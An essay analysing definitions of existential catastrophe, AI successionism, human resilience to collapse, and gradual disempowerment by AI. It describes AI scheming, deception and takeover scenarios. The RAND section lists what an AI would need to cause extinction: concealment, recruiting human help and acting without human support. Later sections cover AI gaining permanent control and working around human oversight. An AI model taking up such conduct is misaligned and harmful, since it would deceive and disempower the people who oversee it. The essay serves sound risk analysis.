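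When *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* came out, a reader in an online discussion proposed the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia, as a past example of an existential catastrophe. According to one disputed theory, the eruption left only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans. Another reader doubted that an event humanity survived could have destroyed most of the future's expected value. The reply was that if the eruption created a high probability of extinction, the future lost that proportion of its expected value at the time. On this account, our ancestors went through an existential catastrophe and then regained most of the lost value by surviving.

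However, near misses don't easily qualify as catastrophes. Greaves cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. Even if the chance was even, the crisis would have removed half of the future's expected value only if war was certain to destroy all of it. If war had a one in five chance of doing that, the expected loss was 10%. The crisis would then have been a very serious risk, but not a catastrophe by either of Greaves's thresholds.

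The definition blurs the distinction between a harm and the risk of a harm, since a large enough risk counts as a catastrophe. This is defensible as advice, because gambling with everyone's future is worth avoiding even if the gamble succeeds. It is less suitable for estimating probabilities, because a forecaster who applied the definition literally would have to include large risks that humanity happened to survive, and would report a higher chance of existential catastrophe than one who counted only permanent ruin.

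Bad news causes a related difficulty. In a case that Greaves calls Secret Lock-in, a dictatorship uses advanced AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else organizes a resistance and reasonably hopes to win. If they discover that the regime is permanent, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, even though the catastrophe happened earlier, when the regime took over.

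Whether the definition gives that answer depends on how we adjust the probabilities. If we use conditioning, we ask what we would believe on learning that the event had occurred. The discovery then counts as a catastrophe because it is such strong evidence of one. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, in which we hold the event's causes fixed and ask what would change if it happened. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one. Similarly, learning that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery itself causes no loss.

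Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem by using objective probabilities, which don't change when someone gets new information. When a reader asked where objective probabilities come from, one of them suggested imagining an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed. Greaves also considers a version of objective probability, based on the chances that appear in our ordinary theories of politics and society, but she leans against it because it isn't clear which theory to use.

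### What "potential" adds

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of the loss of potential. Greaves argues that "potential" is hard to define without using expected value.

Humanity's potential could be defined as the value of the best future that is still possible, but this definition excludes some outcomes that should count as destroying humanity's future. In the example above, the takeover does not reduce humanity's potential, because people might still overthrow the regime and the best future remains as possible as before. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that has only a 1% chance of falling, which is surely bad enough to count. Taken strictly, the definition might not even count extinction, because physics allows a minuscule chance that random fluctuations would put every atom back where it was.

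Potential might instead mean the value we should expect if humanity acted as well as it could from now on. This definition excludes many of the futures that worry people, which would be catastrophic because humanity did not act well.

Greaves concludes that "potential" is best read as expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say so. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that involves the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The word "permanent" excludes an imaginary case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tormented people this century, after which life returns to normal. The total loss could be as great as in extinction, but the future after 2200 would be unharmed.

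It makes more sense to take that word to mean that the event lowers what we should expect for every later period, since Greaves is willing to call a dictatorship with a narrow chance of escape an existential catastrophe. If the word meant that the loss must in fact last forever, nobody could apply the definition to the dictatorship until the end, and the definition would lose its main advantage over one based on actual value.

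Ord's wording is still easier to remember, and it rarely misleads anyone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that all the definitions usually agree. The definitions differ mainly over losses that are probable but uncertain, and over partial losses. Convergence Analysis would not call an event existential if it destroyed 40% of what humanity could have achieved. It proposes the term "non-existential trajectory change" for such cases, but insists that these changes can still be important.

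### Who has to survive

All of these definitions refer to humanity or to Earth-originating life, and both terms are meant to cover more than *Homo sapiens*. Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we value, and suggests that being forever unable to change human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

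Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, agrees that humanity is more than a collection of living humans but disagrees about what else it is. She considers three cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives:

- In Last Man Standing, a disaster leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population.
- In The Stupid Virus, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason, so that there is no more complex language, art or science.
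- In Hell on Earth, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a brutal world government.

Finneron-Burns thinks that in each case humanity has ended even though humans continue. The survival of one happy couple would hardly reassure people who worry about existential risk. She also discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that any earlier one existed. Frick says that the species would survive but that much of what we mean by "humanity" would not.

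These cases suggest that humanity consists of what people can do and enjoy. If so, machines could carry it on without us. Human minds copied into computers, or AI systems that had become conscious, might reason, make discoveries and flourish at least as well as we do. Finneron-Burns rejects this view. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and all four are required. On this definition, replacing people with machines would end humanity even if the machines could do everything people can, and would be no better than extinction.

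If the definition includes flourishing, the people in Hell on Earth would bring humanity back from extinction by overthrowing their government and beginning to live well. It seems more natural to say that humanity existed throughout but was suffering. Bostrom's categories allow this, since a miserable future can be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

The disagreement over the three cases is therefore mostly about words. Bostrom, Ord and Finneron-Burns would all regard a few doomed survivors, a population without reason or a permanently wretched population as a terrible loss of what makes the human future worth having, but they disagree in substance about the machines.

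Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, traces part of this to an older dispute about what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism, so no computer could be one of us, however clever or kind it was. According to the psychological approach, we are minds that happen to depend on bodies, so an artificial mind could be one of us. Writers on existential risk want a definition of "us" that includes our distant descendants and excludes a dangerous AI system, but Sauchelli points out that they seldom provide one.

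### Whether AI could be a successor

A small number of people would welcome humanity's replacement by AI. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, said at a party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people hold such views but that those who do have very influential positions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a range of "successionists", from moderates such as Faggella, who oppose tormenting or destroying people, to the founders of a short-lived religion that planned to worship an AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found four speakers in public debate who held a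 milder view, that AI could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died.

If the future matters because it could contain happiness, knowledge and beauty, it shouldn't matter whether the beings who enjoy them have human bodies. Greaves writes that humanity's replacement need not be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view" as long as the successors are intelligent and sentient. Even replacement by an AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe if the AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives. As Finneron-Burns recounts, the philosopher Derek Shiller went much further in 2017, arguing that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings if they would live significantly better lives than ours.

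Whether replacement by AI would destroy humanity's future then depends on what the successors are like. Bostrom gives the example of a wasted future in which unconscious machines replace people, leaving a civilization that is wealthy and capable but "in a relevant sense uninhabited". *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI systems would have to be conscious to be acceptable successors, and that it would help if they were distinct individuals and had art, philosophy and curiosity. It argues that we probably won't get all of this automatically, because any AI with a goal has a reason to study physics but may have no reason to make music.

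Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, and this uncertainty matters a great deal under the expected-value definition. Suppose that AI successors would be as valuable as people if they were conscious and worth nothing if they weren't, and that the chance of consciousness is 30%. Replacing humanity would then remove 70% of the future's expected value, which even someone with no attachment to the human species should call an existential catastrophe. But if conscious machines would be ten times as valuable as people, the same 30% chance would mean that replacing humanity triples the future's expected value. Anyone who finds that conclusion alarming has a reason to doubt either the tenfold figure or the practice of multiplying it by a guessed probability.

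Finneron-Burns's objection doesn't depend on consciousness. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. On this view, who writes the symphonies may matter only to us, but our kinship with other humans is a legitimate reason to want humanity to continue.

This also offers an answer to a dilemma in *Alignment and succession*, an online debate. One participant argued that people who state what makes the future valuable must accept that machines might have more of it. The participant added that people who instead say each being should pursue its own desires cannot object when a powerful AI pursues its own. But a person can include human beings among the things that make the future valuable. This answer may persuade only humans, because it gives no reason that a neutral judge would have to accept.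 People have also used similar appeals to kinship to exclude other people.

Successionism has other recent opponents. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists it as a risk because it might lead people to give up setting humanity's goals. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a post from October 2025, argues that the idea spreads because the risks of AI are painful to think about and it is a relief to believe that our replacement would be heroic or inevitable. This may well be right, but a comforting belief can be true, so it doesn't show that successionists are wrong.

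*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows how a risk assessment can handle the dispute. It states its assumption that biological extinction would end humanity's prospects, and classifies extinction as existential on that basis. Analysts who think successors could preserve those prospects would have to define what counts as continuity and change the classification to match. This approach seems right because the two sides may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether humanity's future has been destroyed.

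Both sides should also separate the value of the future from the treatment of people now alive. An AI that killed everyone would commit the largest crime in history, even if a flourishing machine civilization followed. The value of the future is easier to judge on its own in a case where nobody dies early, such as one where people gradually choose to have no more children and leave the world to AI systems. Bostrom and Ord could accept that future if the successors were good enough, but Finneron-Burns would still call it the end of humanity.

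*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should take over most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned and well tested, and that their values should develop as they reflect. People would stay alive under this proposal, but if they could never regain control of those decisions, they might have consented to permanent disempowerment. Whether this destroyed humanity's potential or fulfilled it would again depend on what one thinks the potential is for.

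### If extinction is not very bad

Most people would say that human extinction is about the worst thing that could happen, but philosophers disagree about why, and a few deny that it would be bad. Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, made the classic argument that extinction would be especially bad. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people and the second about 83 million more. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is larger, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would prevent all later history. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, there could be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, more than a million for each person now alive.

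Whether those unlived lives count as a loss depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. According to totalism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being across all lives ever lived, so extinction is an enormous loss if future lives would be good on the whole. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist are not worse off, so the harm of extinction may fall mainly on those who die in it. Such a view could treat Parfit's two wars as similarly bad. Greaves says only that the implications of person-affecting views are less clear than those of totalism, because these views come in many forms.

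Two other positions can make extinction look acceptable or even welcome. Some philosophers give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness, and a long future may contain a great deal of suffering. Others argue that humans harm animals so much that humanity's early end might increase total well-being, even if preventing suffering gets no special priority.

There are also reasons besides totalism to think extinction would be very bad. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who regards the human future as a vast shared project that includes justice, science, the arts and the lives of our grandchildren. Extinction would end that project. We may also have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. Parfit described people who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about the highest achievements in art, science and morality, most of which may still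 be to come.

These reasons lead to different verdicts on AI successors. A totalist should welcome happy machines. Someone who cares about great achievements might accept brilliant ones. Adams values continuity with the human past, so his verdict might depend on whether the machines had inherited our traditions or merely taken our place.

Bostrom's two papers also differ on whether an existential catastrophe has to be bad. In 2002, Bostrom's unstated assumption was that being alive is not worse than not existing. If nonexistence were better, extinction would not be an existential disaster. By 2013, Bostrom counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some ethical theories regard as fairly harmless, and added that one such catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Someone who doesn't mind extinction can still use the term in this later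 sense, but can't assume that everything it covers is worth preventing.

The expected-value definition suits fewer views about the future's value, because it judges whether a loss is large by comparing it with extinction. Suppose someone thinks that humanity's future, including its factory farms, is worth no more than immediate extinction. The right side of Greaves's formula is then zero, and any event that made the future even slightly worse would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves is aware of this limitation and adopts the benchmark only on the assumption that premature extinction would be enormously bad. People who reject that assumption need another benchmark. If their objection concerns animals, she suggests measuring the loss by the value of human lives alone.

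They would still have a use for the broader idea. A permanent world dictatorship would harm people who are alive today, so people with a person-affecting view can object to it, and people who prioritize reducing suffering have even more reason to. Both groups might consider existential catastrophes that humanity survives the most important kind.

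## What human extinction or unrecoverable collapse would require

The second of Parfit's two wars, which kills everyone, is more than a slightly larger version of the first. The survivors of the first war are the people who were hardest to reach, such as islanders, mountain herders and crews at sea. Killing them too would probably require some further cause.

Anyone who argues that something could cause human extinction has to explain why it would kill everyone, even though people live in nearly every climate on Earth and get their food in very different ways. They also have to explain why nobody would adapt after seeing what was happening. To argue that something could cause unrecoverable collapse, they would instead have to explain why neither the survivors nor any of their descendants could ever rebuild.

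### Three layers of defense

Harmful events with some new feature happen all the time, but almost none could wipe out humanity. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) attributes this to three layers of defense: prevention, response and resilience. Prevention works because people tend to notice and discourage activities that hurt them. If a disaster starts anyway, people respond by cooperating to contain it. Humanity is also resilient because people live far apart, some go for months without outside contact, and some have several years' worth of stored food.

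A cause of extinction has to get through all three layers, so its probability is a product:

P(extinction) = P(a catastrophe starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global)

If the three probabilities were, hypothetically, 20%, 10% and 1%, the chance of extinction would be 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one probability would halve that chance. A better food reserve could therefore reduce the risk as much as a better early-warning system, even though it does nothing to prevent the disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend significant spending on all three layers in most cases. They also warn about conditions, such as bad global governance, that might never threaten extinction directly but would weaken the defenses.

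### Why some people would probably survive

Luisa Rodriguez, whose research the Forethought Foundation funded, analyzes the last factor in that product at length. She asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation if governments and the industrial systems for food, water and power failed worldwide for more than six months. She considers three disasters, which kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. The two larger ones also damage infrastructure and the climate. She judges extinction exceedingly unlikely in the mildest case, very unlikely in the middle one and fairly unlikely in the worst, which about 800,000 people initially survive.

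One reason is that survivors would have the goods left in shops and warehouses, which were meant for billions of people. In the mildest case, Rodriguez expects those goods to keep them alive for between a year and a decade, giving them time to learn how to farm, fish and find clean water. Many people wouldn't need to learn, since one to two billion are probably subsistence farmers already. The damage would also vary from place to place, so some regions would remain much easier to live in than others.

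History gives mixed evidence on whether survivors of a collapse could live off the land. Humans lived by hunting and gathering for hundreds of thousands of years, through large changes in climate. But Rodriguez also describes well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people were thriving. More than a hundred men of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. Many city dwellers might do no better after a collapse. Still, these cases suggest that someone nearby usually knows how to live off the land, and extinction would require those people to die too.

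A species can also recover from very small numbers. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the planet, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group would suffer more from inherited disease but wouldn't necessarily die out. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Rodriguez begins to think extinction more likely only when the survivors number in the tens of thousands or fewer.

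Her simplest calculation starts with eight million survivors, divided into groups that each have a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of groups.

| Number of groups | People in each group | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
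| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

The alarming result in the last row assumes that a million people facing the same hardships would have a 99% chance of leaving essentially no survivors, which Rodriguez finds implausible. The first row is more informative because it shows that humanity as a whole would be fairly safe even under very pessimistic assumptions about each group's prospects.

Most of that safety comes from assuming that each group's fate is independent of the others'. If there were also a 5% chance of an event that killed every group at once, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. The calculation is good evidence that droughts, epidemics and local wars would not kill off the survivors one group at a time, but little evidence about a cause that affects everyone. Rodriguez acknowledges this and calls the analysis a first step. She drew parts of it from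 popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and interviews. The analysis also leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe, and of centuries of stagnation that end in extinction.

### RAND's study of AI and extinction

Unlike a drought, a hostile agent might look for the people it missed. A 2025 study at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could be such an agent. Michael Vermeer, who led the study with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed.

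The researchers then tried to prove themselves wrong by analyzing how an AI system might exploit three dangers that people often regard as existential: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. A scenario counted only if it killed every human, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was not enough. They asked whether an AI could succeed if it tried, but not whether one would try. They gave no overall probability because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

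They concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but that they could not rule it out. None of their scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be immensely difficult to carry out. The team also identified four general conditions that an AI would have to meet:

- it would need to have extinction as an objective;
- it would need control of the physical systems that create the threat;
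- it would need to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed; and
- it would need to keep operating without human support, because the collapse of society would not by itself kill everyone.

The attempt would fail if any of the four requirements were not met. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that met them all, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI systems more autonomous, and they have observed systems that can scheme and deceive.

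This kind of study is better at showing that something is possible than that it is impossible. Three people examined three dangers, and a fourth that nobody has thought of could behave differently. Being able to describe a scenario also doesn't make it likely, and the study does not show how often an AI would meet any of the four conditions. The study is most useful for identifying obstacles that general claims such as "a superintelligence could kill everyone" leave out. In particular, great intelligence doesn't by itself give an AI control of physical systems or independence from the people who maintain its hardware.

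The first condition is the most debatable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that catastrophic risk doesn't require an explicit intention to harm humanity. People have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, often by taking over their habitats. Vermeer's condition is more convincing when humanity can still fight back, since people would notice that they were dying and try to stop the cause. If they could no longer stop an AI, its indifference to them might be enough to cause their extinction.

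### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies and publicizes these dangers, responded to RAND with a related objection. It argued that the researchers had chosen the wrong threshold, because those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. On this view, an AI would first have to gain control, which is far easier than killing everyone. If its control lasted, it could bring about extinction later, over any length of time.

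This answers part of RAND's case. Secrecy matters while people can still resist, and an AI in secure control would need it less. Being widely dispersed would also protect people less from an agent with centuries to act than from a sudden disaster. The Observatory is also right that RAND gave no reason to expect a very capable AI to confine itself to the three dangers in the study.

But the reply assumes rather than shows that an AI could gain control of the world and keep it permanently, which is the hardest step. The Dutch example is weak support for permanent control, because the occupation ended after five years, when Allied armies defeated Germany. Unlimited time also wouldn't give an AI a motive to kill everyone. An AI in control might have a reason to keep people alive, or no reason to harm them. If it did kill them, it would still need to survive without human labor.

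The reply also shifts the argument from extinction to permanent disempowerment. If an AI had taken control and nobody could ever remove it, humanity would already be permanently disempowered, whether or not anyone died later. The case resembles Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story of the totalitarian regime and the supervolcano, in which the real catastrophe was the takeover. RAND's finding is still useful evidence about how hard it would be to kill everyone, but it is much weaker evidence about existential catastrophe as a whole, which RAND did not set out to study.

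### How long recovery takes

Even if some people survived a collapse, they might never rebuild. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) combines archaeological and historical evidence to estimate how long rebuilding could take. For the earliest period, researchers use radiocarbon dates, since larger populations leave more remains. Riris and colleagues pooled 16 such studies covering the past 30,000 years. Every region studied had repeated population declines. Most took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest lasted about 2,000 years. Populations that had suffered frequent declines tended to recover faster, which is mildly worrying because today's global civilization has little experience of recovering from them.

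Jehn then divides the path from hunting and gathering to modern industry into three stages.

| Stage | Typical time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | About 2,000 years | Past population declines and the spread of farming in the Near East |
| Early farming to a complex preindustrial society | About 2,500 years | 23 regional histories of growing social complexity |
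| Preindustrial to industrial society | About 500 years | The falling share of workers in agriculture |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn calls the figures very rough. They describe a bad case in which survivors lose even farming, but they assume favorable conditions such as a warm, stable climate. Jehn took the typical time for each stage from a different set of cases, so the total does not describe any actual society's path through all three stages.

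A more basic limitation is that the table shows how long each stage takes when it happens, not how likely it is. Modern humans have farmed for only a small part of their roughly 200,000 years, so the move to farming may depend on rare conditions. The evidence is more encouraging for complex preindustrial societies, which arose independently in China, Europe and the Americas. Industrialization arguably began only once, in Great Britain, and spread from there. Historians still disagree about why it began there, and one case is a poor basis for estimating how often it would happen again.

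A second industrial revolution may be harder because people have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. One reader of Jehn's review argued that industrial society depended so heavily on finite fuels that it might never return once they ran short. But cities and landfills contain large amounts of refined metal that survivors could collect without mining, which may make industrializing again easier. Jehn thinks humanity would probably return to preindustrial levels within a few thousand years if the environment were not too badly damaged, but is quite uncertain about anything beyond that.

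Knowledge could speed up recovery. China reduced the share of its workforce in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years, partly because it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialized. Jehn doubts that survivors of a global collapse could do the same, as no industrial countries would be left to copy. But they might have books, machines and seeds. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilizations collapse and recover, treats both the extent of recovery and the delay before it as things that preparation can improve. Its examples include "recovery kits" of essential knowledge and the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which holds more than a million seed samples. It also suggests learning from people who design warnings for nuclear waste sites, since they too have to communicate with readers who may not share their language or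 institutions.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks that a collapse would be unlikely to lead to extinction or be unrecoverable, but that neither can be ruled out. Belfield is more concerned that the political and ethical systems dominating the recovered world might be worse than today's. A society that regained its technology under a permanent tyranny would still have lost its chance of a good future.

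According to Carrington's *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (2025), Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studied more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, thinks civilization will most likely destroy itself. An announcement of one of Kemp's lectures, NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), says that past collapses were usually good for most people but that this will change. Both could be true, since farmers could still grow food after an empire fell, but few people today could feed themselves if the shops closed for good.

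Kemp's and Belfield's views may be compatible, since someone can expect a collapse and also expect the survivors to rebuild. Historical evidence is more useful for judging how societies fall than whether a worldwide collapse would be permanent, because every past collapse was local. Survivors could trade with neighbors, move elsewhere or learn from intact societies.

### Slow recovery and permanent collapse

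*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery will never come. The city of Rome, for example, had about a million inhabitants in antiquity, shrank dramatically in the fifth century and did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s. For most of that time, anyone judging by population alone could have concluded that the loss was permanent. A claim of permanence therefore needs evidence about why recovery would remain impossible. A forecaster who only means "not recovered by 2500" should predict that instead.

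An example with invented numbers shows why waiting is a poor test of whether a collapse is unrecoverable. Suppose that in each century the survivors have a 2% chance of rebuilding and a 0.1% chance of dying out. After 1,000 years, there is still an 81% chance that neither has happened, and the average wait for one or the other is about 4,800 years. Yet the survivors eventually rebuild in about 95% of cases, because recovery is 20 times as likely as extinction in any given century.

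Now suppose that rebuilding is impossible because the survivors lack an essential resource that nothing can replace. After 1,000 years, the world might look much the same as in the first case, with small towns and simple tools. An observer could distinguish the two only by finding out what was preventing recovery. Evidence that a collapse is permanent would therefore have to show what prevents recovery, such as the lasting loss of farmland or of every usable energy source, and rule out alternatives that people might discover later.

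The difference between a recoverable and a permanent collapse matters greatly to anyone who values the distant future. Five thousand years of poverty would be terrible for the people who lived through it, but it would be only 0.0005% of the billion years that Bostrom estimates people could live on Earth. In a permanent collapse, humanity might lose nearly all of those years' potential. A slow recovery is also dangerous, because a second disaster could strike while the population is small and turn an initially recoverable collapse into extinction.

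### From a hazard to a permanent outcome

The arguments so far each concern one part of a longer process. Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki set out the whole of it in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which they published in October 2026. They describe a chain in general terms, without constructing any particular scenario:

1. An AI system, or people using one, create a hazard.
2. The hazard has serious effects in the real world.
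3. Those effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. A catastrophe affects civilization as a whole.
6. People fail to preserve or recover what a viable future needs.
7. The outcome is existential.

Each step from one stage to the next needs its own evidence. An AI system's high score on a science test might help show that it could create a hazard, but not that the effects would spread or that nobody could intervene. A cyberattack that disrupted several countries would be evidence for the middle stages, but it wouldn't show whether survivors of something much worse could rebuild. Rodriguez's analysis is relevant only to whether the last two stages end in extinction.

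The order of these stages is illustrative. Some may happen together, and a process may begin partway down the list. Blocking one essential stage lowers the risk from that pathway, but other pathways might not require that stage. A gradual loss of control needs a different list of stages, because it might not involve a disaster.

Breaking an argument into many stages can also make it look weaker than it is. If a skeptic assigns a 50% chance to each of five steps, the product is only about 3%. That is correct only if each 50% assumes the earlier steps have happened. If attempts to intervene have failed, for instance, the institutions that would organize rebuilding may have failed too, so the later steps may be much more likely than they seem in isolation. The Sienickis note that the same institutions and infrastructure can support both prevention and recovery. They ask for a separate argument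 for each step but don't assume the steps are independent.

### An accounting formula

The Sienickis also give a formula for the total probability of an existential catastrophe involving AI:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means a civilization-scale disaster, and Q is the probability of avoiding extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment if one happens. The last term covers cases with no such disaster, including a gradual and permanent loss of control.

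Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, that Q is 90%, and that there is a 2% chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe. The first part of the formula gives 10% × 10%, or 1%, so the total is 3%. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would reduce the total to 2.5%. Raising Q to 95%, perhaps through better food reserves and stores of knowledge, would have the same effect. Neither measure would reduce the 2%, which is most of the risk in this example. Leaving out the last term of the formula amounts to assuming that its probability is zero.

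The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, so it holds whatever the real numbers are and can't show whether the risk is high or low. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls it an accounting identity and gives no estimates for any of its terms. The formula is still useful for locating disagreements. RAND's work suggests that extinction is hard to reach even after a catastrophe, whereas the Existential Risk Observatory is worried about an AI that takes control, possibly without a catastrophe. These views concern different terms, so a strong argument about one term may leave the other unchanged.

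Q is also easy to overestimate, because it counts only outcomes in which people avoid unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Suppose that after a catastrophe there is a 1% chance of extinction, a 5% chance of unrecoverable collapse and a 6% chance of permanent disempowerment. If these outcomes never occur together, the chance of at least one is 12%, so Q is 88%. If every case of extinction or collapse also involves permanent disempowerment, the chance of at least one is only 6%, so Q is 94%. A study of extinction alone would correctly report a 99% chance of avoiding it, but would leave out most of the danger in either case.

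Q, the chance of recovery after a catastrophe, can even fall while the world becomes safer. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and 100 of those catastrophes are permanent, Q is 90%. If a new safeguard then prevents 600 of the recoverable catastrophes and 20 of the permanent ones, 300 recoverable and 80 permanent catastrophes remain. Q drops to about 79%, although the existential risk from catastrophes has fallen from 1% to 0.8%. A government that tracked only Q would conclude that the safeguard had made things worse.

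## How people could survive but permanently lose control

Unlike a collapse, permanent disempowerment doesn't have to start with a disaster. Anyone who argues that it could happen gradually has to explain how billions of people with votes, jobs and property could lose their influence, and why neither they nor their descendants could get it back.

### Two conditions

People are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way to regain it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, meaningful influence means being able in practice, through suitable institutions, to shape the goals that matter, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI systems operate. It doesn't require supervising every decision or understanding every machine.

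Ordinary delegation meets neither condition. Suppose a city council lets an AI system plan its bus routes, and after ten years no employee can plan them as well as the system does. The council still decides whether the buses should serve the hospital or the airport, and residents can vote the council out. If the system does badly, the council can cancel the contract and hire planners from elsewhere. The city depends heavily on AI but has kept its influence and its ability to change course.

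If the supplier began to ignore the council's instructions, the city would lose influence over its buses, but probably only until a court intervened or the contract ran out. The loss would be permanent only if no court, rival supplier or human planner could ever take over. People would be permanently disempowered only if they lost control in a similar way over nearly all of society's most important decisions, including decisions about who may change the AI systems.

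People could also keep their formal authority while losing real influence. A parliament might still vote on every bill, even though its members could no longer tell what the bills would do and officials would ignore a vote against one.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, since humanity has no central authority or stated objectives. On this view, humanity could lose control as small delegations to AI accumulate, even if many of them were sensible for the people who made them.

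### The gradual disempowerment argument

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that such delegations could disempower everyone, even if no AI system tried to seize power. They called this process gradual disempowerment.

The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a population that mostly consents to their rule. These needs protect people even in countries without free elections, because a ruler who lets the workforce starve also loses tax revenue.

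AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people. Once AI systems are better and cheaper than human experts, a company that insists on employing people will lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that does the same may fear falling behind its rivals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because of competition or because they trust the systems. In active loss of control, AI systems work around or oppose human oversight.

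*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes how the economy, culture and the state would then drift away from human interests. People would lose first their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. AI systems would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and might learn to exploit people's weaknesses. The state would become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no working means of democratic participation.

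The cultural change is the least obvious. Until now, beliefs that left people unable to work or feed themselves have tended to die out with those people. If machines did all the work, harmful beliefs could spread much further before anything stopped them.

Normally, people can use one of these areas to correct problems in another. Voters can make the state tax or regulate companies, and journalists can warn voters. The argument is that each loss of human influence weakens these checks. Companies that no longer need workers have more money for lobbying, a state funded by taxing those companies has less reason to listen to voters, and AI-produced culture may lead people to see handing over power as progress. By the time most people want to reverse the process, they may have lost the means to do so, such as strikes, which work only if employers need their labor.

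Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a comparison. Many of their governments need little from their citizens and give them little say, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that it is dangerous when citizens lose economic leverage, but that strong institutions can sometimes survive it. The comparison is only partial, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

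### How smaller harms could add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it might once have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse.

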